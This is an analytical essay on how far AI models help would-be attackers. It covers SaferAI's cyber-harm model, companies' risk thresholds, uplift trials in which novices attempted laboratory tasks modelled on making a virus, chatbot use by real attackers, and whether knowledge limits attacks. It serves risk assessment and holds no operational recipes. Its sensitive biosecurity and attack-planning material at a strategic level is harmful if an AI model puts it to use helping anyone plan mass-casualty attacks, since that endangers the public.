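The example also assumes that AI helps everyone equally. Untrained people would gain even less if they can't act on its advice, as the threshold exceedance researchers believe, while experts would gain more if they get better answers by asking better questions. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise.

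### Models that multiply attempts, success and harm

A threshold is either crossed or not, so it gives no estimate of how much harm to expect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from December 2025 led by the research organisation SaferAI, tries to provide one for cyberattacks. It measures harm in dollars:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

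The first two factors together correspond to A. The researchers built nine scenarios and labelled each by the attacker's ability, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable institutions). They estimated each factor without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI able to solve every task in the two benchmarks they used.

The best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. The estimate fell for espionage at OC5 and for ransomware attacks on large companies at OC3, but the researchers found no clear relationship between the attacker's ability and the uplift. If AI mainly supplied missing knowledge, one might expect it to help the least capable attackers most.

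This is weak evidence against that expectation. With only nine scenarios, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The scenarios also differ in their targets and methods, so comparing an amateur's phishing campaign with a state's espionage operation doesn't isolate the effect of ability.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced most of the estimates. Nine human cybersecurity experts worked through one scenario over two rounds. For the others, the researchers had Claude play five imaginary experts, and one human expert reviewed the results. Where the researchers could compare the two methods, the human experts predicted a much larger rise in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimated decrease for OC5 espionage may partly be an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. If the simulated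 experts misjudged some levels of attacker skill more than others, they could have hidden a real pattern or created a false one.

The researchers also divided the uplift among the four factors, using logarithms because the factors multiply. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and multiplies the chance of success by 1.5, harm triples, and the number of attackers accounts for log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63 per cent, of the change. No factor dominated across the scenarios, though attempts per attacker was never the largest.

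The gap between the two levels of AI matters more now than when the report appeared. In several scenarios, the simulated experts expected the risk to rise sharply once AI could remove a specific bottleneck, such as the need for a sophisticated exploit, which it could not yet do. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out cyber capabilities at its Critical level. The report's estimates for AI in 2025 are probably too low for current systems.

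Kempkey and colleagues apply a three-factor version to catastrophic terrorism, multiplying attempt rate, success rate and severity. They judge how likely each factor is to rise through three routes. Each cell of this table gives their judgment for the near term, then for when AI is more advanced.

| Route | More attempts | Higher success rate | Greater severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills brought from conflict zones | Unlikely; unlikely | Likely; highly likely | Unlikely; realistic possibility |
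| Planning with AI | Realistic possibility; likely | Realistic possibility; likely | Unlikely; realistic possibility |
| Coordination through AI | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Unlikely; realistic possibility |

The wording comes from a scale that British intelligence analysts use. It describes how confident Kempkey and colleagues are that a factor will rise, so a "highly likely" increase could still be tiny. All the judgments assume that armed groups and individuals get access to sufficiently capable AI.

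Their most confident judgment is that skill people gain in conflict zones raises the success rate. They support it partly with Hegghammer's finding that plots including returned fighters were more likely to kill, though the difference was not statistically significant. Fighting abroad can also draw the authorities' attention to a plotter.

Kempkey and colleagues think AI avoids the risk of exposure that comes with human instruction. A human instructor can adapt advice to a plotter's circumstances but may be an informant, while AI can adapt its advice without another person knowing about the plot. If they are right, past data on training would underestimate what AI could do, because those data reflect both the benefit of instruction and the risk of exposure. But a company may monitor conversations with its AI, as Anthropic's action against the scientists shows. Someone who runs a downloaded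 model privately would avoid that monitoring.

### How much help counts as "material"?

The companies' thresholds depend heavily on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the wording of the High level does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

In Righetti's scenario, enabling another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If the extra deaths were proportional to the share enabled, there would be about 12 a year at 0.01 per cent and 120,000 at 100 per cent. Two people could therefore read the same threshold and have in mind risks that differ by a factor of 10,000. This is only a rough guide because the scenario also includes help with planning.

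*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The scores predate the 2026 frameworks.

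Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it avoids precise tests because AI is developing too quickly to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore calls for developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe, but concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The CB-2 threshold includes some rough quantities, such as the team's budget and number of specialists, but doesn't specify how much more likely the team must be to succeed.

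The threshold exceedance framework offers one possible numerical definition of material uplift. Experts score attack plans that people write with and without AI. For uplift to be material, at least one score must improve by at least 10 per cent of its scale, and the improvement must be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. This must hold both when people use AI from the start and when they use it to revise an existing plan.

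A threshold fixed at a gain of 10 per cent of the scale suits outcomes that are already fairly likely but works badly for rare ones. A rise in the chance of mass casualties from 50 to 60 per cent would meet it, but a rise from 1 to 9 per cent would not, even though that would multiply the expected number of such attacks by nine. In one of the study's four domains, technical experts gave the AI-assisted plans an average chance of mass casualties of 2.6 per cent. Even if AI were responsible for all of that, the gain would be too small to count. A large enough gain in the scores for individual stages of a plan would still count under the framework.

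A further test assesses whether AI-assisted plans are reliable enough to be dangerous. For three of the four domains, the researchers set the cutoff at the share of past plots in START's records in which someone actually used a weapon, which ranged from 7 to 55 per cent. Experts' average estimate of the chance that a plan would deliver a weapon had to exceed that share. The cutoff is therefore lowest where past plotters failed most often. The test covers only plans made with AI, so plans made without it might also pass.

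These weaknesses are easy to find because the researchers published their cutoffs. Stelling and colleagues, whose organisation, SaferAI, led the work on the cyberattack model, want companies to publish theirs too. The SaferAI researchers advise against using that model's exact numbers for decisions yet, which lends some support to Anthropic's caution. But that advice doesn't explain why a company couldn't at least publish a range, such as one for the share of novices it would consider too many.

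## What trials and known cases show about help from AI

A model crosses one of the companies' thresholds if it gives enough help to a particular kind of person. The most direct way to measure that help is an uplift trial, in which researchers give AI to some people but not to others and compare the results. Random assignment avoids the selection effects that weaken most of the evidence on past attackers. However, the participants are paid volunteers doing harmless tasks, so a trial can measure skill but not intent.

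### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly choose who gets AI. The others, the control group, use the resources people would ordinarily have, such as the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and ideally the people who mark the results don't know who had AI. In a large trial, able and hard-working people will be spread about evenly between the groups, so a clear difference in results is probably due to AI, but in a small trial chance may put most of them in one group.

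Researchers should also count everyone they assigned, including those who drop out. Suppose 20 weak participants in the control group give up, while AI encourages 20 similar people to carry on and fail. Comparing only those who stayed would make it look as if AI lowered the success rate.

A trial's control group determines what the trial can show. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection had 20 novices write plans for making a dangerous virus. Reflection compared its own model, Beam, with a rival model, Kimi K3, and found no significant difference. It concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the comparison can't show that, because the difference would also have been zero if both models had tripled the quality of the plans.

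### Written plans and on-screen tasks

Early trials mostly tested planning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two from 2024. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI, and OpenAI found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4 among 100 participants. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested were much weaker than current ones. By 2025, Anthropic's small trials had found that its models gave novices notable help with planning, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

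A larger study of on-screen work found a big effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is an odds ratio, so it overstates the difference, as START's 2.41 does. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with only the internet and a little over 17 per cent with AI, roughly three and a half times as high.

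Only ten of the 57 participants did the written and multiple-choice tasks, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The others, who could program, typically did one coding task each. Counting answers therefore overstates how many people the study tested.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't show that the novices had become as capable as experts. On most of the tests, the best AI model alone outscored novices using AI, which suggests that the novices often didn't make full use of the AI.

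AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology exercise in which the control group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suggest removed the need to search for it. If so, part of AI's benefit elsewhere may come from finding the right source quickly. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

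Answering questions correctly is also different from carrying out an experiment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

### From the screen to the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a hands-on test at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model from 2024, and five had only the internet.

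Three people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one in the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. After two attempts, the totals were four with AI and three without, although the control group's figures for the separate attempts add up to only two. With groups of this size, even five successes against two would not be statistically significant.

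Experts also briefly helped participants who got stuck, so the control group had more than ordinary resources. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and say its results are consistent with uplift. The same results would be equally consistent with no effect. An earlier eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

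*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run by the non-profit Active Site. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt each task as often as they liked.

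The tasks used harmless materials to represent parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants had internet access, and 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. They had to work out what to do and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

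The researchers decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. The table gives the results for each task. Its percentages are reconstructed from the published ratios and differences, except those for cell culture and for the core tasks together.

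| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

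None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a P value of 0.059 from a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would give about 0.1. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks. If AI had no effect on any of them, five independent comparisons would produce at least one P value of 0.059 or lower about one time in four.

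Other measures suggest that AI did help somewhat with cell culture. On average, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others, a statistically significant difference. Excluding people based on attendance can undo the balance that random assignment creates, but similar numbers dropped out of each group, so the bias is probably small.

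People with AI also got further. Four of the tasks had 22 intermediate steps in total, and a larger share of people with AI completed each step except one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through the whole task.

In the trial, previous biology experience made no measurable difference to success at cell culture, but each additional standard deviation of non-verbal reasoning ability nearly doubled the odds. This suggests that slight differences in experience matter less than general ability, which databases of attackers almost never record. All the participants were novices, however, so a trained biologist might still have an advantage. The researchers also gave the reasoning test at the end of the trial, and only 127 people took it.

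### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The researchers planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily miss a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent, the trial would still have had about a one in four chance of missing it.

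The results are therefore compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that assumes AI's effects on them are related. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability of at least some benefit. The range makes a very large average effect unlikely, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the estimate relies on the assumption that the tasks are similar. For the core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32, although slightly fewer people completed them with AI than without it. The ratio was above 1 because better results on the other tasks raised the estimate.

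The low success rates also create a problem for future trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because an easy task leaves no room for AI to help. That works if AI lets most people succeed, but detecting a smaller effect on a hard task requires many more participants. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent would require about 430 people in each group, compared with about 40 for a rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

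Still, the trial is relevant to some threat models. Righetti, one of its senior researchers, had earlier considered a scenario in which AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus. In the trial, the 95 per cent interval for AI's effect on completing the core tasks runs from a drop of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. Mid-2025 models therefore seem unlikely to have enabled another 10 per cent of people like these participants to complete even the simplified tasks in eight weeks. However, most participants had not finished a degree, and an attacker might spend years on the work.

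### What forecasters expected

The results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They may have underestimated how hard their routine work is for a beginner.

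After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. The median then rose to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold gain in the success rate only about doubled the forecasters' original estimate of the risk.

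The forecasters' definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, and helping novices would do little to change the risk of accidents in professional laboratories. If accidents made up much of the original 0.3 per cent, the forecasters could have expected a large rise in deliberate outbreaks and still given the same answers. Their answers therefore may not mean that they thought something other than skill was holding attackers back.

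They also predicted that only 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. A repeat with current models would be a better guide than that forecast, because AI's scores on biology tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

### Bad advice and lack of practice

The gap between the on-screen and laboratory results has two main explanations. One is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which written advice may not supply. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. The other explanation is that the advice was wrong and novices couldn't tell.

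In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found evidence for the second explanation. They and colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI. For the DNA assembly task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

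The notebooks showed that many of the 56 people had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56).

If all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices and then succeeded as often as those who did, about 25 of the 77 people with AI would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that better advice alone could have considerably raised the success rate on one of the three core tasks.

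Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect future trials could find more uplift. Their findings weaken the argument that the trial proved tacit knowledge is the main barrier, but tacit knowledge is still a barrier. Of the 29 people whose choices could have worked, 17 still failed.

Novices may also have used AI poorly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, even though images could have helped them find out what had gone wrong. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use would not necessarily have helped. Participants had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, and many people now have far more experience with it.

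All the laboratory results come from models much weaker than those of late 2026. A commentary on the trial by Righetti (METR, 2026) notes that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was under way, and recommends running such trials about every six months. It also suggests that trials may underestimate how much AI can help people in the real world, who have time to learn to use it and can get better tools.

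Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Both groups' success rates are therefore a poor guide to how many people could make a virus on their own. The effect of these conditions on uplift is harder to predict, because AI might also help someone find materials or plan a project.

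The trial covered only novices. METR points out that it would be much harder to test whether AI helps experts develop new weapons, which is the concern behind thresholds such as CB-2. Researchers would have to recruit teams of experts and decide what counts as success in work that nobody has done before.

### Attackers who used chatbots

Trials leave out people who want to kill, so reports of attackers who used AI attract a lot of attention. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that the man responsible for an explosion outside a hotel on New Year's Day had used ChatGPT to help plan it. He was a serving US Army Special Forces soldier with far more training than most attackers, and he killed only himself.

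A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people. The local sheriff said the accused student had taken part in training programmes run by the sheriff's office, and records in the criminal case include the student's conversations with ChatGPT. The following month, a man with no known military training bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself. According to a federal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the bomber had used an AI chat application.

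In February 2026, an 18-year-old with no known specialist training killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said it had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the attacker in June 2025. The ban shows that the attacker had used a chatbot, but not that the chatbot made the attack possible or deadlier.

In these four cases, the person with the most training killed nobody else, and the deadliest attacker had no known specialist training. The cases don't show that training makes attackers less dangerous or that AI caused the deaths. Nobody knows what any of these people would have done without a chatbot. They might have found the same information elsewhere, attacked in another way or given up.

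Some attackers will have used chatbots just because many people do. If 40 per cent of people the attackers' age use chatbots, about 20 of every 50 attackers will have used one even if AI has no effect on violence. News reports would cover some of those 20 as cases of AI-assisted violence, and few would mention that the other 30 had not used a chatbot. To show that chatbot users are more likely to attack, a researcher would need to know how common chatbot use is among similar people who never attack anyone.

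Comparing attackers who used AI with those who didn't would not settle the matter either. Suppose half of 100 attackers plan carefully and kill four people each, and the other half act in haste and kill one each. If 80 per cent of the careful planners and 20 per cent of the hasty attackers use AI, AI users kill an average of 3.4 people and the others 1.6. AI would appear to double the average number of deaths per attacker even though it had no effect.

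Records of AI use may also have the same bias as records of military service, if police and reporters search phones and computers most thoroughly after the deadliest attacks. Like any list of attacks, these cases leave out failed plots, including any in which bad advice from an AI misled the plotter or an AI company noticed the conversation and alerted the police.

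## Is knowledge the binding constraint?

Teaching someone to make a weapon adds to the danger only if ignorance was holding that person back. Threat models that focus on missing knowledge rest on four premises:

1. Some people want to kill on a large scale.
2. They do not know how.
3. AI can supply the knowledge.
4. Nothing else then stops them.

If all four premises hold, AI that teaches better will lead to more deaths. The last premise is stronger than necessary, because deaths would still rise if some would-be attackers lacked only knowledge. The dispute is therefore about how many such people there are.

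### The premises and the evidence

Some people want to kill on a large scale. START counted 439 mass-casualty plots by American extremists alone. Far fewer people seem to want a weapon that spreads disease. Righetti relied partly on Rose Hadshar's database, in which about two science or engineering graduates in 30 years might have chosen such a weapon if they could have made one. Terrorists often want publicity more than the highest possible death toll, and a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. But people who act alone have fewer allies to protect, and a doomsday cult might welcome indiscriminate death.

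Whether attackers lack knowledge depends on the weapon. The Violence Project's data include 44 mass shooters with no recorded firearms experience who each killed at least four people. Among American extremists with military backgrounds, police stopped far more plots than the plotters' own errors did. But for some biological weapons, even trained scientists, such as Aum Shinrikyo's, have lacked the right expertise.

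Some armed groups have more educated members than the second premise suggests. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, Peter Bergen recalls a study he did with Swati Pandey of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. However, someone trained in engineering is still a novice in virology. The study also covered only attacks that went ahead, so these men may not be typical of plotters.

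The evidence for the third premise is mixed, and most of it comes from models weaker than current ones. AI greatly improved novices' answers on screen, but models from mid-2025 did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed laboratory tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* confirmed material uplift in written attack plans for only one of four kinds of weapon.

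The fourth premise is the weakest. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that AI developers describe possible attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An AI system that only answers questions supplies none of the last four directly.

### When doubling knowledge doubles deaths

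Suppose 100 people start plots in a decade (A = 100) and each executed attack kills ten people (L = 10). To carry out an attack, a plotter must know enough, obtain materials and escape detection. Half can obtain the materials and 40 per cent can escape detection. At first, 20 per cent know enough.

If the three hurdles are independent, the share of plots executed (p) is the product of the three shares, 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04. Four attacks go ahead and kill 40 people.

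But the same capable people may tend to clear every hurdle. In the extreme case, everyone who clears the hardest hurdle also clears the other two, so the scarcest factor alone determines p, which equals the smallest of the three shares.

| Share who know enough | Deaths if the factors multiply | Deaths if the scarcest factor sets the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 100 |
| 20% | 40 | 200 |
| 40% | 80 | 400 |
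| 80% | 160 | 400 |

The two columns start at different levels because capable people waste less of their ability when they have everything else they need. The important comparison is how each column changes. When the factors multiply, every doubling of knowledge doubles the deaths. In the other model, this holds only until 40 per cent of plotters know enough. After that, deaths stop rising because the extra knowledge goes only to people whom the police would catch anyway.

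Real plots probably fall between these extremes. Experts who reviewed Righetti's work pointed out that anyone able to make a virus in a laboratory is probably also better than average at overcoming practical obstacles. Righetti therefore raised the estimated share of such novices who would succeed, though the new figure is 50 per cent in the text and 26 or 33 per cent in the tables.

AI may also make several steps of an attack easier at once. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins, could ease four of the seven steps in a biological attack. It cites Sandberg and Nelson (2020), who showed mathematically that easing several steps raises the chance of completing them all. For example, if seven independent steps each succeed half the time, 0.8 per cent of attempts complete all seven. Raising the success rate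 of four steps to 75 per cent increases overall success about fivefold, to 4 per cent.

### The case that something else binds first

Several organisations with money, recruits and a wish to kill have failed to build weapons of mass destruction. Bergen's largest example is Islamic State, which had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's but never developed an effective programme. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological research but has not demonstrated a serious operational capability, according to Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin in CTC Sentinel's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026).

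These failures show that resources are not enough, but the groups may have lacked knowledge, so someone who thinks expertise is the main barrier could cite the same cases. Both groups were also at war with much more powerful enemies, which would have disrupted their work however much they knew.

The evidence on motive favours the sceptics more because it includes people who already have the expertise. Transformer compares the many new biology PhDs with the few biological attacks, which suggests that hardly any experts want to attack, and the practitioners Olvera interviewed thought other weapons suited almost any aim better. COVID-19 tested whether terrorist groups lacked interest or only awareness, because it showed the whole world what a virus could do. According to research that Righetti cites, the pandemic did not seem to make Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.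 Kempkey and colleagues add that groups which depend on local people for recruits and money risk losing that support if they kill indiscriminately.

Glazzard and colleagues argue that terrorists choose tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to use, and that they innovate by adapting everyday objects rather than doing advanced science. They base this on historical examples and on two published lists of the features that attract terrorists to a technology, though they concede that nobody has validated either list. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) likewise predicts that people will misuse AI mainly for conventional attacks, which already kill thousands every year. The knowledge needed for many such attacks was never very scarce, so AI might add little to each one, but conventional attacks are far more common than unconventional ones.

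Kempkey and colleagues also point out that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. They conclude that the difficulty of carrying out an attack mattered more than the lack of instructions. But they note that a manual can't answer questions or help when something goes wrong. If readers failed for that reason, they still lacked knowledge, and AI could supply what the manuals left out.

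The case that knowledge is not the binding constraint is strong for ordinary attacks, because unskilled people do kill and failed plots usually fail because police stop them. For weapons that few people can make, the same case shows that other barriers exist, but not that they stop attackers before a lack of knowledge does.

### Does the rarity of attacks show a lack of motive?

People rarely start a project they expect to fail. Righetti compares someone who expects to spend a year on a weapon with a 1 per cent chance of success with someone who expects to spend three months with a 20 per cent chance. The second project offers 80 times the chance of success per year of effort. If would-be attackers think this way, greater ability will increase the number of attempts, A, and the small number so far is weak evidence about how many people would like to attack.

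Public records may also omit most attempts. For one toxin, they show about one incident in the United States every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year probably intend to use it. If those experts are right, motive is more common than the records suggest, and most of these people must have failed, given up or faced unpublicised police action.

Olvera objects that AI also makes bombs and cyberattacks easier, so it does not yet give attackers a reason to switch to biological weapons. That would be true if AI helped equally with every kind of attack. But AI probably helps most where knowledge is scarcest, and an attacker who has already chosen a biological weapon doesn't need a reason to switch.

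Righetti's model can be used to separate the effects of ability and motive. The table gives its central estimates, first without AI and then in the scenario where AI teaches laboratory skills and helps with planning. The last row is the product of the others.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
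| Able to make the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.05%, then 1% |
| Able to overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million capable people per year | 0.3, then 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Share of expected attacks | 76%, then 21% | 20%, then 61% | 3%, then 18% |

(Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the text treats it as the share who succeed.)

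Multiplying these estimates by Righetti's 20 per cent chance that an attack causes an epidemic gives a yearly risk of about 0.15 per cent without AI and 1.1 per cent with it. If AI changed only ability, the risk would be about 0.7 per cent. If it changed only motive, the risk would be 0.19 per cent. So a little over half of the increase remains without Righetti's assumption that easier methods would tempt more people to try.

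Righetti also tested larger changes among science and engineering graduates. Raising their laboratory success rate to 10 per cent kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their attempt rate to one per million kept them below 33,000. Raising both took expected deaths above 100,000. Righetti says that other bottlenecks limit the effect of each change alone, but no factor in the model is strictly binding, because the factors multiply. A tenfold rise in the graduates' success rate makes their own attacks ten times as likely, but only roughly triples the total because they initially account for a fifth of it.

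The six subject experts who reviewed the model expected a smaller increase. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, while Righetti's rose from 0.15 to about 1 per cent.

How many capable attackers AI adds depends on how many of the people who want to attack already can. According to *Dark Speculation*, Karnofsky thinks the two groups hardly overlap, while Righetti assumes that capable PhDs are ten times as likely to try as capable graduates. Imagine 20 would-be attackers, and suppose that AI gives the necessary ability to an extra tenth of the population. If none of the 20 had it before, about two of them gain it. If 1 per cent of them had it, like everyone else, about two still gain it. AI adds nothing only if nearly all 20 were already capable. The threat model therefore requires only that some motivated people lack ability and have, or can get, everything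 else, which is a weaker claim than Karnofsky's.

An increase in catastrophic risk could go unnoticed for a long time. The chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind is 98.5 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.15 per cent, and about 90 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Ten years without one would barely help anyone tell these risks apart, although the higher risk means nearly seven times as many expected deaths. Studies that find no effect of skill on ordinary attacks are even weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a few very large attacks can account for most of the deaths.

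The same arithmetic can make almost any frightening scenario look important, because a large enough death toll outweighs a tiny probability. Glazzard and colleagues warn that attention and money spent on hypothetical catastrophes can't go to more likely threats. They point out that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Righetti's answer is to estimate the risk and compare it with others, such as natural pandemics. But Righetti's range for expected deaths with AI is too wide to settle many of these comparisons.

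### How AI differs from a training camp or a manual

Militants can learn from an AI system without travelling or contacting other militants, both of which have exposed many plots. Some still learn through contacts. Bergen reports on a study published in July 2026, for which Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They had used AI to plan attacks, and members of Islamic State had come to teach them how. Earlier that year, Glazzard and colleagues had cited Hegghammer's impression that jihadists were not using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. Juelich's interviews show that at least one group has found a use for it, though not for weapons of mass destruction.

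Using AI may also leave records. Glazzard and colleagues note that a plotter's use of AI could give the authorities advance warning or evidence afterwards. In the invented example, suppose AI raises the share of plotters who know enough from 40 to 80 per cent, but its records reduce the share who escape detection from 40 to 30 per cent. If the factors multiply, deaths rise from 80 to 120 instead of to 160. If the scarcest factor sets the result, deaths fall from 400 to 300.

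This protection disappears if the plotter runs a downloaded model, because its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it, as James Zhang explains. But the plotter would be using a somewhat weaker model. In June 2026, Zhang cited an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that downloadable models lagged six months to a year behind the best closed ones, and noted that the gap had narrowed considerably.

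AI can also help while the work is under way, which a manual can't. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a test of specialised questions about laboratory problems in virology. The best AI model answered 43.8 per cent correctly, compared with 22.1 per cent for virologists answering questions within their own specialities.

Help of this kind could partly make up for weak motivation. In a survey that Righetti used, the median respondent gave science and engineering graduates a 0.8 per cent chance of making a virus after three months of effort, 3.5 per cent after six months and 7 per cent after a year. Few people would persist for at least a year, but those who did accounted for 63 per cent of the expected successes. If AI compressed a year's learning into three months, someone willing to work for only three months would become almost nine times as likely to succeed. The laboratory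 trial of mid-2025 models found no such acceleration, though wrong advice was part of the reason.

AI agents can also do part of the work themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three experiments in which a robot followed instructions written by an AI model and assembled DNA correctly. Another system used a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do by hand. Growing cells and assembling DNA were two of the three core tasks in the novice trial, and many participants failed at each.

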